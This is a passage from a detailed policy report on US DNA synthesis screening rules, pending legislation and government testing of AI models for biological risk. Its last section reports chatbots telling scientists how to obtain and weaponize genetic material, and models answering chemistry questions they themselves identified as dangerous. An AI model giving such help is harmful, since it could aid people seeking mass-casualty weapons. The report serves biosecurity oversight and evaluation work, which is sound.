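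At least one of these agencies, the Department of Energy, prepared early. Its *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), dated November 22, gave grant officers instructions for awards involving life-science research and for technical assistance to such research. The department's accompanying letter cited as a reference Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked two months later.

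The framework also included a second, stricter stage. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, until October 13, 2026, a provider had to look for any "Best Match" to a sequence on its list of concern, which at that stage meant federally regulated agents. In this method, software compares an order with a database of known sequences and flags the order if its closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin. A sequence that more closely resembles a harmless organism passes.

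After that date, providers would also have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. This was close to what CSIS and others had been asking for. The minimum length for screening was also due to fall from 200 nucleotides (single letters of DNA or RNA) to 50. A lower minimum catches more, but short sequences are more likely to appear in several organisms, so it also produces more false alarms and more of the staff work that Gronvall described.

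Agencies were due to start enforcing the funding condition on April 26, 2025, nine days before Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework.

### Eighteen months of uncertainty

OSTP's 90-day deadline passed on August 3, 2025, and the replacement came on November 5, 2026. In between, agencies told grantees very little about which rules to follow. The notice on ASPR's page included no guidance on whether to keep checking providers' declarations.

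The National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded within two days to the order's passages on dangerous research. Its *Implementation Update* told scientists that the order superseded how the agency had been applying the Biden administration's 2024 policy on high-risk experiments. The update did not tell them where they could buy DNA, so universities had to put together their own advice. Rutgers, for example, gave researchers the framework's requirements and its definition of a sequence of concern, along with the clause in Trump's order giving OSTP 90 days to change them.

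Outside observers disagreed about what had happened to the framework. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* states that the administration "nixed" it, promised something bigger and then largely lost interest. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, credits Trump with speeding up the move toward mandatory screening, because his order told OSTP to add enforcement to the framework. On October 2, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) warned companies that the switch to function-based screening was eleven days away and that the government had still not issued the promised guidance on how to make it.

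Ram's reading best fits the text of Trump's order, but ChinaTalk's is probably closer to how people behaved, because agencies had little to gain from enforcing rules that were about to change.

The delay occurred even though OSTP had outside advice. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025), which brings together researchers, companies and government, wrote to OSTP in support of the order's approach. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, Weathers (2025) made the case in terms likely to appeal to the administration, praising the order for putting "America First" by keeping dangerous genetic material away from bad actors. He published the paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation on July 9, 25 days before OSTP's 90-day deadline.

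The delay probably did less harm than it might have, because many large providers kept screening voluntarily. Gammack, who heads a company that makes synthetic DNA, describes this practice in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Many providers follow a protocol that their trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, based on the federal guidance. Gammack calls the system useful but "largely an honor system", because it can't stop a competitor from skipping screening to win an order.

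Other federal law did not fill the gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the only federal biosafety and biosecurity rules with enforceable legal penalties are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a fixed list of pathogens and toxins. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025) describes recent policy as a move from controlling organisms to controlling sequences. During these eighteen months, however, there was little to enforce the new controls on sequences.

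Meanwhile, NIST continued to work with outside partners on better screening standards through its program *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. These standards would matter a good deal once the replacement framework appeared. The old framework was still in place on October 13, 2026, so its 50-nucleotide minimum and function-based test formally applied for 23 days before the White House replaced it.

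### What the 2026 policy requires

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), like its predecessor, sets conditions on federal research funding. According to NTI, recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The requirement also applies to subrecipients, such as a university that receives part of another university's grant. Most of the detail that follows comes from NTI's account of the policy.

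To qualify, a supplier must put every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener that NIST has verified. Verification is the biggest change from the 2024 framework, under which a company chose its own software and vouched for the result. NIST will write the standards for screening and verification, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also red-team both screeners and suppliers.

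How well the policy handles sequences redesigned by AI will depend heavily on that list and algorithm. If NIST defines danger mainly by resemblance to known pathogens, the policy could be weaker on this point than the stage of the 2024 framework it replaced. Defining danger by function instead would meet one of the experts' most persistent requests.

Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years, the period HHS had recommended since 2010. The 2024 framework called for suppliers to report suspicious orders. Under the 2026 policy, the verified screener also reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve. NIST is to standardize the procedures and timelines. The company that stands to lose the sale therefore no longer decides alone whether to report an order, and the FBI could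 get a fuller picture than it would from scattered reports by individual companies.

Benchtop synthesizers need a different kind of control because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without ordering it. The 2024 framework covered the sale of the machines. The 2026 policy goes further by requiring the machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

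The penalties come from Trump's May 2025 order and apply to whoever holds the grant. Suppliers have no grant to lose, so the main pressure on them is that they can't sell to federally funded laboratories without certification.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy takes account of the convergence of AI and biology but places its duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on those who build biological design tools or the AI models behind them. In effect, the government has chosen to check designs when someone tries to turn them into physical DNA.

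The phase-in runs to October 2027, which leaves little time for delays. NIST has to write standards before it can verify a screener, a supplier needs a verified screener to qualify, and a laboratory can comply only once a supplier has qualified. A delay at NIST would hold up both suppliers and laboratories. If no supplier qualified in time, agencies would have to postpone the rule or leave their grantees with nowhere to buy.

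### One order under each set of rules

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal life-science grant and a privately funded firm each order the same piece of DNA, 60 nucleotides long. That is enough to encode 20 amino acids, the units that make up proteins. Laboratories routinely use pieces of about this size, and nearly all are harmless.

| Period | Federally funded laboratory | Private firm |
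|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework, April 26 to May 5, 2025 | Must buy from a provider that has declared its compliance. The order is shorter than the 200-nucleotide minimum, so the framework does not call for a sequence check. | May buy from anyone. No federal rule calls for a check. |
| Gap, May 5, 2025, to November 5, 2026 | The framework remains on paper, but enforcement is doubtful. From October 13, 2026, the order exceeds the new minimum of 50. | May buy from anyone. Any check depends on the provider's own practice. |
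| 2026 policy, fully in force from October 2027 | Must buy from a certified supplier, which puts the order through a NIST-verified screener, verifies the customer and keeps the record for at least eight years. | May buy from anyone. Any check still depends on the supplier's own practice. |

Under the 2026 policy, a laboratory's DNA order goes through a check that the 2024 framework did not yet require when the funding condition began. A government agency has tested the screening software, and federal authorities are notified if the screener flags the sequence.

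Little changes for a private firm. Its order might still get the same scrutiny if it used a certified supplier, because a supplier that has paid for a verified screener may find it simplest to run all its orders through it. NTI points out that nothing obliges the supplier to do so. The requirement to screen "every order" evidently applies only to customers the policy covers.

### How experts received it

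*Science* published the first reactions in an article by Phie Jacobs, which Homeland Security Newswire summarized as reporting "tempered praise" for the policy. According to 王's account of the article, Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. The 2024 framework was already a condition of funding on paper, so calling it voluntary slightly understates it. But the description is fair in practice, because the condition had hardly begun before its replacement was announced, and it required no proof of compliance beyond a company's own statement.

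Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, because it will make DNA harder to misuse and because the government has at least started to act. He thought some key wording was still vague and expected a lot of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

The most common complaint is that the policy leaves out private buyers. Esvelt raised it, and NTI made it the center of its response. The policy does seem to acknowledge the problem. It states that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", and its preamble notes that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. NTI calls the first passage an aspiration because the policy offers no details and no means of enforcement.

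Esvelt hoped the policy would push companies to screen all their customers anyway. That is plausible for suppliers that sell to both universities and private firms, and it is essentially Gronvall's earlier argument about making screening financially worthwhile. But the policy does nothing about suppliers whose customers are all private, so the experts' request for legally required screening has been only partly met.

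Gronvall also worried about older equipment. The rules for benchtop synthesizers apply only to newly made machines, and many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. An owner who wants to print DNA without asking permission has no obvious reason to accept, so these offers may be least effective with the owners they most need to reach.

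She also pointed out that the policy applies only within the United States, while the supply of DNA is international. About 34 percent of the world's synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Three months before the policy came out, Hopkins (2026) argued in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules on who may sell into the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would adopt it to keep their American customers. Her argument is sound but only partly answers the objection, because a funding condition gives Washington much less leverage than a rule for the whole market would. A foreign supplier that can do without federally funded customers can ignore the condition.

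Endy thought NIST had to do a great deal in a short time with no certainty of getting the money, and NTI noted that the policy itself makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". The uncertain funding may be the most serious objection, because it affects the part of the policy that is strongest on paper. Leaving out private buyers limits how many orders the policy reaches, but without verified screeners it would hardly work even for the laboratories it covers. The likeliest stopgap would be the kind of self-declaration that the administration set out to replace.

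More broadly, Gronvall warned against relying too heavily on screening, which she saw as one tool among many. People can alter an organism without ordering new DNA, and she wanted more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defenses that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

The policy could also be short-lived. It calls for a review at least every four years, and companies deciding whether to pay for certification have already seen one framework replaced. NTI wants Congress to pass a law covering every supplier, and bills to do so were already before both chambers when the policy appeared.

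## What has Congress enacted, and what remains in committee?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring DNA companies to screen their orders. The House had approved one screening bill, which would support voluntary standards. S. 3741, a Senate bill that would make screening mandatory across the American market, was still in committee, as was H.R. 10197, a newer House bill on the same subject. The annual defense authorization act, which could also include a screening requirement, had not passed either. Any of these bills not enacted by the time a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

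Progress looks greater in the biotechnology commission's own figures. According to NSCEB's *Monthly Newsletter* (2026), 40 of its recommendations had "seen bipartisan legislative action" in the House or Senate by August 1, and members had introduced 32 standalone bipartisan bills containing them. That is a lot, given that the commission's final report made 49 recommendations, and having four members of Congress as commissioners probably helped. But a standalone bill counts as soon as a member introduces it, and most bills go no further.

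### The defense authorization acts

Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for decades, so members often try to attach bills to it that can't get their own vote. The biotechnology commission began this way. The acts for fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 became law, but none made DNA screening compulsory.

The best-known biotechnology measure to take this route is the BIOSECURE Act, which is aimed at Chinese suppliers. It bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" and limits the use of those companies' products in federally funded work. The House passed it as a separate bill in September 2024, but negotiators left it out of the defense act for fiscal year 2025. Congress adopted a revised version a year later, in the act for fiscal year 2026. Earlier drafts named specific Chinese companies, including the genetics company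 BGI and the drug manufacturer WuXi AppTec. The final version instead requires the White House budget office to draw up a list.

This fits the commission's emphasis on competition with China, but it does very little about misuse. It would not affect an American company that screened no orders, and carefully screening every order would not necessarily keep a Chinese company off the list.

The act for fiscal year 2027 is having more trouble passing than its predecessors did. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, and the Senate committee approved another by 18 to 9 on June 12, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. On July 14, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate version because of military action against Iran and the size of the budget, according to MeriTalk's *House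 Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its version on July 22, by 219 votes to 206 according to MeriTalk, or 216 to 212 according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*.

Staff from the two chambers began reconciling the texts in September anyway, according to *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Holland & Knight in The Legal 500. In November, Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some key lawmakers then began to worry that the act might fail for the first time in decades.

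Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that by December 3, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had taken a procedural step toward combining the defense act with a stopgap spending bill. Congress needed to pass the spending bill by December 11 to keep the government open, and Thune thought the defense act could pass if it had another bill "to ride on".

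Holland & Knight expected the final act to be one of the main vehicles for national security measures "that cannot move independently". A bipartisan screening mandate would seem to fit that description. But NTI, writing in mid-November, was aiming for a screening law early in the next Congress, which suggests that it did not expect one in the December package. The AI provision that MeriTalk describes in the House version would create a program to track incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department's own AI systems, rather than mandate screening.

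### Bills from 2023 to 2025

Members of Congress proposed bills on gene synthesis before most of the expert reports came out. The Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act, introduced in the Senate on July 18, 2023, would have required HHS to update its screening guidance and gather public comments on a list of sequences of concern. *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023) records no action after the bill went to the Senate health committee. HHS still met the bill's main aim by publishing revised guidance that October.

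The executive branch also moved faster than Congress on the risks covered by the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act of the same year. The bill's bipartisan sponsors were Representatives Anna Eshoo and Dan Crenshaw and Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called it "a crucial step toward identifying and addressing major new risks". It did not become law, but Biden's 2023 AI order soon told the Department of Homeland Security to assess much the same danger.

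The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, first introduced in 2023, was more ambitious. According to AEI, it would have set mandatory screening protocols, created a system for verifying them, and restricted where federal agencies could buy gene synthesis products. These ideas reappear in S. 3741.

In July 2025, Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 4729, which would write Trump's May 2025 order on biological research into law. The House sent the bill to two committees. According to Congress.wiki (2025), the bill would make the order legally binding, so it would no longer be a policy that a later president could change. That would fix the weakness that undid Biden's order. But a bill that only repeats the order would also keep its limits, including its reliance on federal money to enforce screening.

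### The voluntary standards bill

The screening bill that has advanced furthest would impose the lightest duties. Members introduced the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act as H.R. 9194 in July 2024, and the House Science Committee approved it that September, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024). It did not become law before that Congress ended, so its supporters started again in the next Congress with H.R. 3029.

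The text prepared for the House floor (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the director of NIST to convene a consortium of companies, universities, nonprofits and customers. The consortium would agree on best practices for screening, keep them up to date, and draw up plans to guide NIST's research. NIST would report to Congress within 18 months of the consortium's first meeting. Nobody would have to follow the results, which the House Science Committee promoted as a strength in a summary describing the bill as improving biosecurity "without regulation".

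According to the Congressional Record (2026), the House took up the bill on July 20, 2026, and passed it under suspension of the rules. This fast procedure is for widely supported bills and requires a two-thirds majority. In the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*, Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, called it an important step. The Senate received the bill on July 21 and sent it to its Commerce Committee, which already had S. 3741.

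H.R. 3029 could matter more than its modest terms suggest because it would authorize $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031 (BillTrack50, 2026). NIST has no guaranteed funding for its work on the 2026 screening policy. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. The timing is also a problem. Even if the consortium first met in January 2027, its report would not be due until the middle of 2028, well after the policy takes full effect.

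### Who would have to screen under S. 3741

Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), on January 29, 2026. The bill would cover anyone who makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the United States, and anyone who makes, distributes or resells the machines that synthesize it. It would apply regardless of who the customer is or where the money comes from, so it would reach the private buyers that the 2024 and 2026 funding conditions missed.

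Foreign companies with American customers would have to comply, but an American company that sold only abroad apparently would not. NSCEB's 2024 paper called for security standards for providers based in the United States as well as those that ship to it, and NTI now wants a law that also covers sales to foreign customers. Without that change, an American supplier could legally fill an unscreened order from overseas.

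### Who would write the rules

The Commerce Department would have to issue regulations within a year of enactment, in coordination with the head of NIST. It would then have to review them at least every two years, far more often than HHS has updated its guidance. The bill leaves most technical questions to the regulations. For example, it sets no minimum length for the sequences that companies must check.

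Companies would have to screen for every sequence on a list of sequences of concern that Commerce would draw up with other agencies and outside experts. The public could suggest additions. A faster procedure would let the department add new sequences provisionally, possibly using software that scans the scientific literature.

The bill does not mention artificial intelligence. Its provision most relevant to AI-designed proteins would direct NIST to research and prototype "sequence-to-function models", which would predict what a piece of DNA does. Companies would have to use function-based screening only if Commerce wrote it into the rules. NTI wants a final law to also require NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

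The bill does more about buyers who split a dangerous order among several companies. Each company would need to be able to send privacy-protected information about suspicious orders to a shared system that looks for pieces that belong together. Commerce or an independent organization could run the system. This is close to what Hopkins proposed and firmer than the AI Action Plan's recommendation.

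Industry would also get several concessions. Suppliers could offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with a good record, and they could skip customer checks for products that are clearly harmless. The Commerce Department would help companies with orders whose screening results are ambiguous. Those are the orders that take up expensive staff time, so this could be a real saving if the department hired people with enough expertise.

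### Audits and penalties

Auditors would check whether companies had properly screened their orders and customers, and testers would try at random intervals to get past their defenses. A company that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem. If it did not do so in that time, it could lose its official recognition as a compliant supplier.

A noncompliant company would lose any customer who receives federal funds, because the bill would allow such customers to buy only from compliant suppliers. The wording covers "any person who receives Federal funds", which is much broader than the life-science grantees in the 2026 policy. A company with only private customers would lose little business, so the threat of a lawsuit matters more to it. The attorney general could sue, and the court could order the violator to stop or award damages of up to $750,000 against a company or $500,000 against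 an individual. Both limits would rise with inflation.

It is unclear whether the $750,000 limit applies to each unscreened order or to the whole case. A small supplier would fear either, but if the limit covers the whole case, a large one might treat the payment as a business expense. A court order to stop the violation would then be the more serious threat.

These penalties apply only to failures to screen orders or check customers. A grantee who bought from a noncompliant supplier would break the rules but face no damages under the bill, although the terms of the grant might impose a separate penalty. The enforcement section also mistakenly refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist. Committees usually correct such drafting errors when they start work on a bill.

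### Other federal rules and state law

The new regulations would replace existing voluntary federal guidelines on screening, which clearly include the 2023 HHS guidance. They probably wouldn't replace the 2026 policy, because it is binding on recipients of federal money, so grantees and their suppliers could have to follow two sets of federal rules. The bill doesn't require the two to be combined, though Commerce could write its regulations to match the policy.

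As introduced, S. 3741 does not mention state law, so states could generally keep their own rules unless courts found that they conflicted with federal ones. Gammack, who supports the bill, worries that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer, but the bill would not prevent one.

### What else the bill contains

Two other parts of the bill deal with oversight more broadly. NIST would create a "governance sandbox" where it could test biosecurity tools and try out different ways of regulating biotechnology with experts from outside government. OSTP would have 90 days to review all federal authority over biosafety and biosecurity and plan how to improve it. The review would have to consider whether the country needs a new agency. The biotechnology commission had already concluded in 2025 that it does. The bill describes screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a complete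 strategy.

S. 3741 authorizes no money for any of this, so Commerce and NIST would have to pay for it from existing budgets unless Congress provided more. The bill is also the clearest sign so far of the commission's influence on screening legislation, because it cites work by the commission, the Government Accountability Office, and several administrations that found gaps in federal oversight. A press release from Senator Tom Cotton's office, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), lists the commission among the bill's supporters, along with the synthesis companies Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies.

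### The June 2026 open letter

On June 3, 2026, a much larger group called on Congress in an open letter to make screening mandatory. Two Washington policy organizations, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), were the main organizers, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Gammack and Twist's Emily Leproust signed for the DNA industry. Inglesby, Esvelt, Endy and NTI's president, Christine Wormuth, also signed.

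The letter says that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in their own specialties, but it calls the evidence on present-day risk "genuinely mixed". It mainly argues that screening was a good idea before AI and remains one whatever happens next. That helps explain why Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*, signed the same letter as the chief executives of AI companies.

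Some of the signatories had a commercial interest in the proposal. The rule would place its duties on DNA suppliers, so AI companies could support it at little cost to themselves. The synthesis companies that signed have more at stake, but many of the larger suppliers already pay for screening, and a mandate would make their competitors pay for it too. Hopkins lists "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks of screening policy. These interests don't make the proposal a bad one, and the former security officials and academics who signed didn't share them. But industry support is weaker evidence than it looks that the rule would be strict enough.

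The letter's signatories praised "the legislative efforts currently underway" without endorsing a particular bill. One of their two main requests was that suppliers record all orders and sequences, so that investigators could trace a threat that got through screening. S. 3741 does not explicitly require such records. Commerce might add the requirement, since auditors can hardly check old orders without records. If it did not, the bill could weaken current practice, because it would replace the HHS guidance on keeping records.

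The letter's positions on state law seem to conflict. The signatories wanted "a consistent national standard" but also encouraged states to consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines. Encouraging states makes sense in case Congress doesn't act, and using existing guidelines might limit the differences between states. The signatories wanted Congress to act "this session".

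### H.R. 10197

The House got its own new bill on August 31, almost three months later. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) gives the bill's purpose as improving "the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce" and records support from both parties. Congress usually relies on its power to regulate commerce when it sets rules for private business, and such rules apply whether or not a business takes federal money.

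NTI thinks H.R. 10197 and S. 3741 each have strengths and wants their sponsors to merge them. Under its version, every provider, reseller and maker of benchtop machines would have to use verified screening and check customers, regardless of who was paying. Commerce would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years, as in S. 3741, and NIST would have authority to test and verify the screening software. This would extend independent testing, the strongest feature of the 2026 policy, to the buyers that policy leaves out.

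The House sent H.R. 10197 to the Energy and Commerce Committee rather than to Babin's Science Committee, which had just got the voluntary standards bill through the House. This may partly explain why the House has moved faster on standards than on a mandate. The Science Committee oversees NIST and can readily give it more work, while rules for a whole industry belong to Energy and Commerce, which has many other demands on its time.

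### The September letters and hearing

On September 9, Babin and Rich McCormick, who chairs the oversight subcommittee of Babin's committee, wrote to the heads of the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. According to National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026), they asked whether the agencies had carried out the biotechnology commission's recommendations, what threats were emerging, and whether the agencies needed more powers or money.

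The agencies could not have carried out some of those recommendations without Congress. The bill to authorize the Energy Department's "Web of Biological Data", for example, was still pending that summer. A "no" from an agency might therefore reflect inaction by Congress as much as by the agency. The question about extra powers was probably more useful, since lawmakers could learn from the answers which recommendations needed legislation.

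McCormick's subcommittee held a hearing a week later, on September 16, titled *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (House Science Committee, 2026). The witnesses were Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, Joshua Hodges of the Hoover Institution and Gronvall of Johns Hopkins. All came from outside government, so members could not question officials from the three agencies about the letters there.

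National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes two more bills, announced on September 24, that would protect biological data and biotechnology facilities from malicious actors. With an election six weeks away, the bills had little chance of passing before the end of the year.

### When the 119th Congress ends

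A Congress lasts two years, and its unfinished bills do not carry over. A member can reintroduce the same text in the next one, but the bill gets a new number and has to go through committee again. Votes in the old Congress no longer count, even if one chamber passed the bill.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What supporters would have to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 | Passed the House; leaders negotiating a joint text | Committee approval and House passage |
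| H.R. 3029, voluntary screening standards | Passed the House; in a Senate committee | House passage |
| S. 3741, mandatory screening | In the Senate Commerce Committee | Introduction |
| H.R. 10197, security of DNA synthesis | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee | Introduction |
| H.R. 4729, the 2025 biological research order as law | Referred to two House committees | Introduction |

Among the screening bills, H.R. 3029 would lose the most progress if this Congress ended before enacting it. Its forerunner lost a committee approval when the previous Congress ended. The two bills on the wider market have made less progress, and NTI's plan to merge them would require a new text anyway.

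The new Congress will have Democratic majorities, so Democrats will chair the committees that decide which bills to take up. Screening has had sponsors from both parties, which should make it less vulnerable to the change than most subjects, though the new chairs will have their own priorities. Even if Congress passed S. 3741 in its present form in the first months of 2027, suppliers would not be affected right away, because Commerce's deadline for writing the regulations would fall in early 2028.

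## What happened to government testing of AI models for biological risk?

DNA screening can stop a dangerous plan only when someone orders the material. Testing AI models aims to act earlier, by checking whether a model would help with such a plan before the public can use it. The US government has tested frontier models since 2024 under voluntary agreements with their developers, and biosecurity is one of its stated priorities. But it has published little of its findings, and there is no public sign that any agency regularly tests biological design tools.

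### How testers look for biological risk

The quickest way to test a model is to give it a written exam of specialist questions and compare its score with that of human experts. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote a well-known exam called the Virology Capabilities Test, which came up throughout a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on AI and biology, according to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*. Exams are easy to repeat on each new model, but they don't test whether a person could follow a model's instructions to grow a virus, and SecureBio regards it as an open question how the scores relate to real-world risk.

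Tests also become less reliable over time. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them. A high score may then reflect practice more than ability, so he wants testers to keep their questions private. OpenAI took a similar approach with its GPT-6.2 model, according to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). It collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis.

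Specialists can also question a model at length, as an attacker might, and judge whether its answers would work. Developers frequently give government testers versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. With full safeguards, a model's refusals could hide its capabilities.

In April 2026, *The New York Times* reported that chatbots had told scientists how to buy raw genetic material, turn it into a weapon and release it in public, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. Beginners, unlike scientists, often can't tell which parts of such advice are right, so an answer that alarms an expert might not be much use to them.

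Trials with novices are meant to settle that question. Testers give some novices a language model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. The difference is called the model's "uplift". In February 2026, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, wrote that models kept improving on biology exams but that it was still unclear whether they gave novices any uplift. Their own study used tasks done on a computer.

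A group called Active Site had already run a trial in a real laboratory in 2025, in which language models did not clearly help the novices. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If bad advice, and not only a lack of laboratory skill, held the novices back, the reassuring result may not hold for newer models, and the models in the trial are now more than a year old.

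Another kind of test measures which prompts a model refuses to answer. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts in three groups: a few subjects that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict for everyone, riskier subjects suitable for verified researchers, and ordinary biology. The same model's responses to the same prompts can change after release, so the results of earlier tests can go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model, already released, went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to 57 percent in early November 2026.

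AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, are harder to test than models that only answer questions. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, warns that an agent combined with a biological tool may have abilities that don't show up when testers examine each alone. Results from different developers are also hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats vary, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

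### What the reports wanted from government

The reports disagreed about how much of the testing the government should do itself. CNAS asked for an assessment of the whole process of making and using a weapon. This is hard for any tester, because an exam alone can't cover the whole process and a laboratory trial covers only some of the steps.

Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons programs, which most company staff and academics can't see, and they can keep their questions secret indefinitely. These advantages could make their tests better than any public benchmark, although outsiders would have to take the results on trust.

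In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, again asked the United States to invest in model evaluation and safeguards. The request followed a public meeting on June 4, two days after President Trump signed an order on testing frontier models.

### The testing program since 2024

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published results that included biological tasks. In November 2024, the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies. Evaluators from those agencies can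 take part in the tests, and the taskforce regularly gives feedback on them.

By the time Trump took office, the government already had much of what CSIS would request for language models in August 2025. The testing program worked through agreements with companies, so it did not depend on the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order. That may be why it outlasted the order.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and made it industry's main contact for testing commercial AI systems. Biological risk remained part of its work. Hopkins notes that the AI Action Plan's instruction to test frontier models, with help from agencies with expertise in biological risks, was consistent with the announcement of the new center. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), also published in June, OpenAI said it was continuing to work closely with CAISI.

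In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities and had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The center changed its name again in the fall of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is still the same office at NIST.

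### What is public and what is not

NIST has named the five companies, given the total number of evaluations and explained in general terms how the evaluations work. It has not broken the total down by subject, so it could include many biological tests or only a few. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and some biological work may well happen there, since detailed results could help an attacker. But classification doesn't explain why the public can't learn how many models had a biological test, or whether any developer delayed or changed a model because of one. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no example.

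Steph Guerra, a biologist who worked at the White House and then at NIST, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she "built out the federal government's capacity" to evaluate AI models for national security vulnerabilities. Her account is one reason to think the government's work is substantial. The government clearly hired people who understood biology, though we can't tell from this what they found.

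The center's most detailed recent public work is about chemistry. In October 2026, Scale released DualChem, a set of 600 questions that it developed with the center under a partnership announced in February 2025. Experts wrote questions that could serve good or bad purposes, such as how to synthesize a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best was about 67 percent accurate. Models usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dangerous.

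The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to Fenkell. He thinks Scale could easily repeat the exercise in any other field, but the first benchmark took about 20 months. At that pace, a biological version started now might not be ready until 2028, though a second benchmark should take less time.

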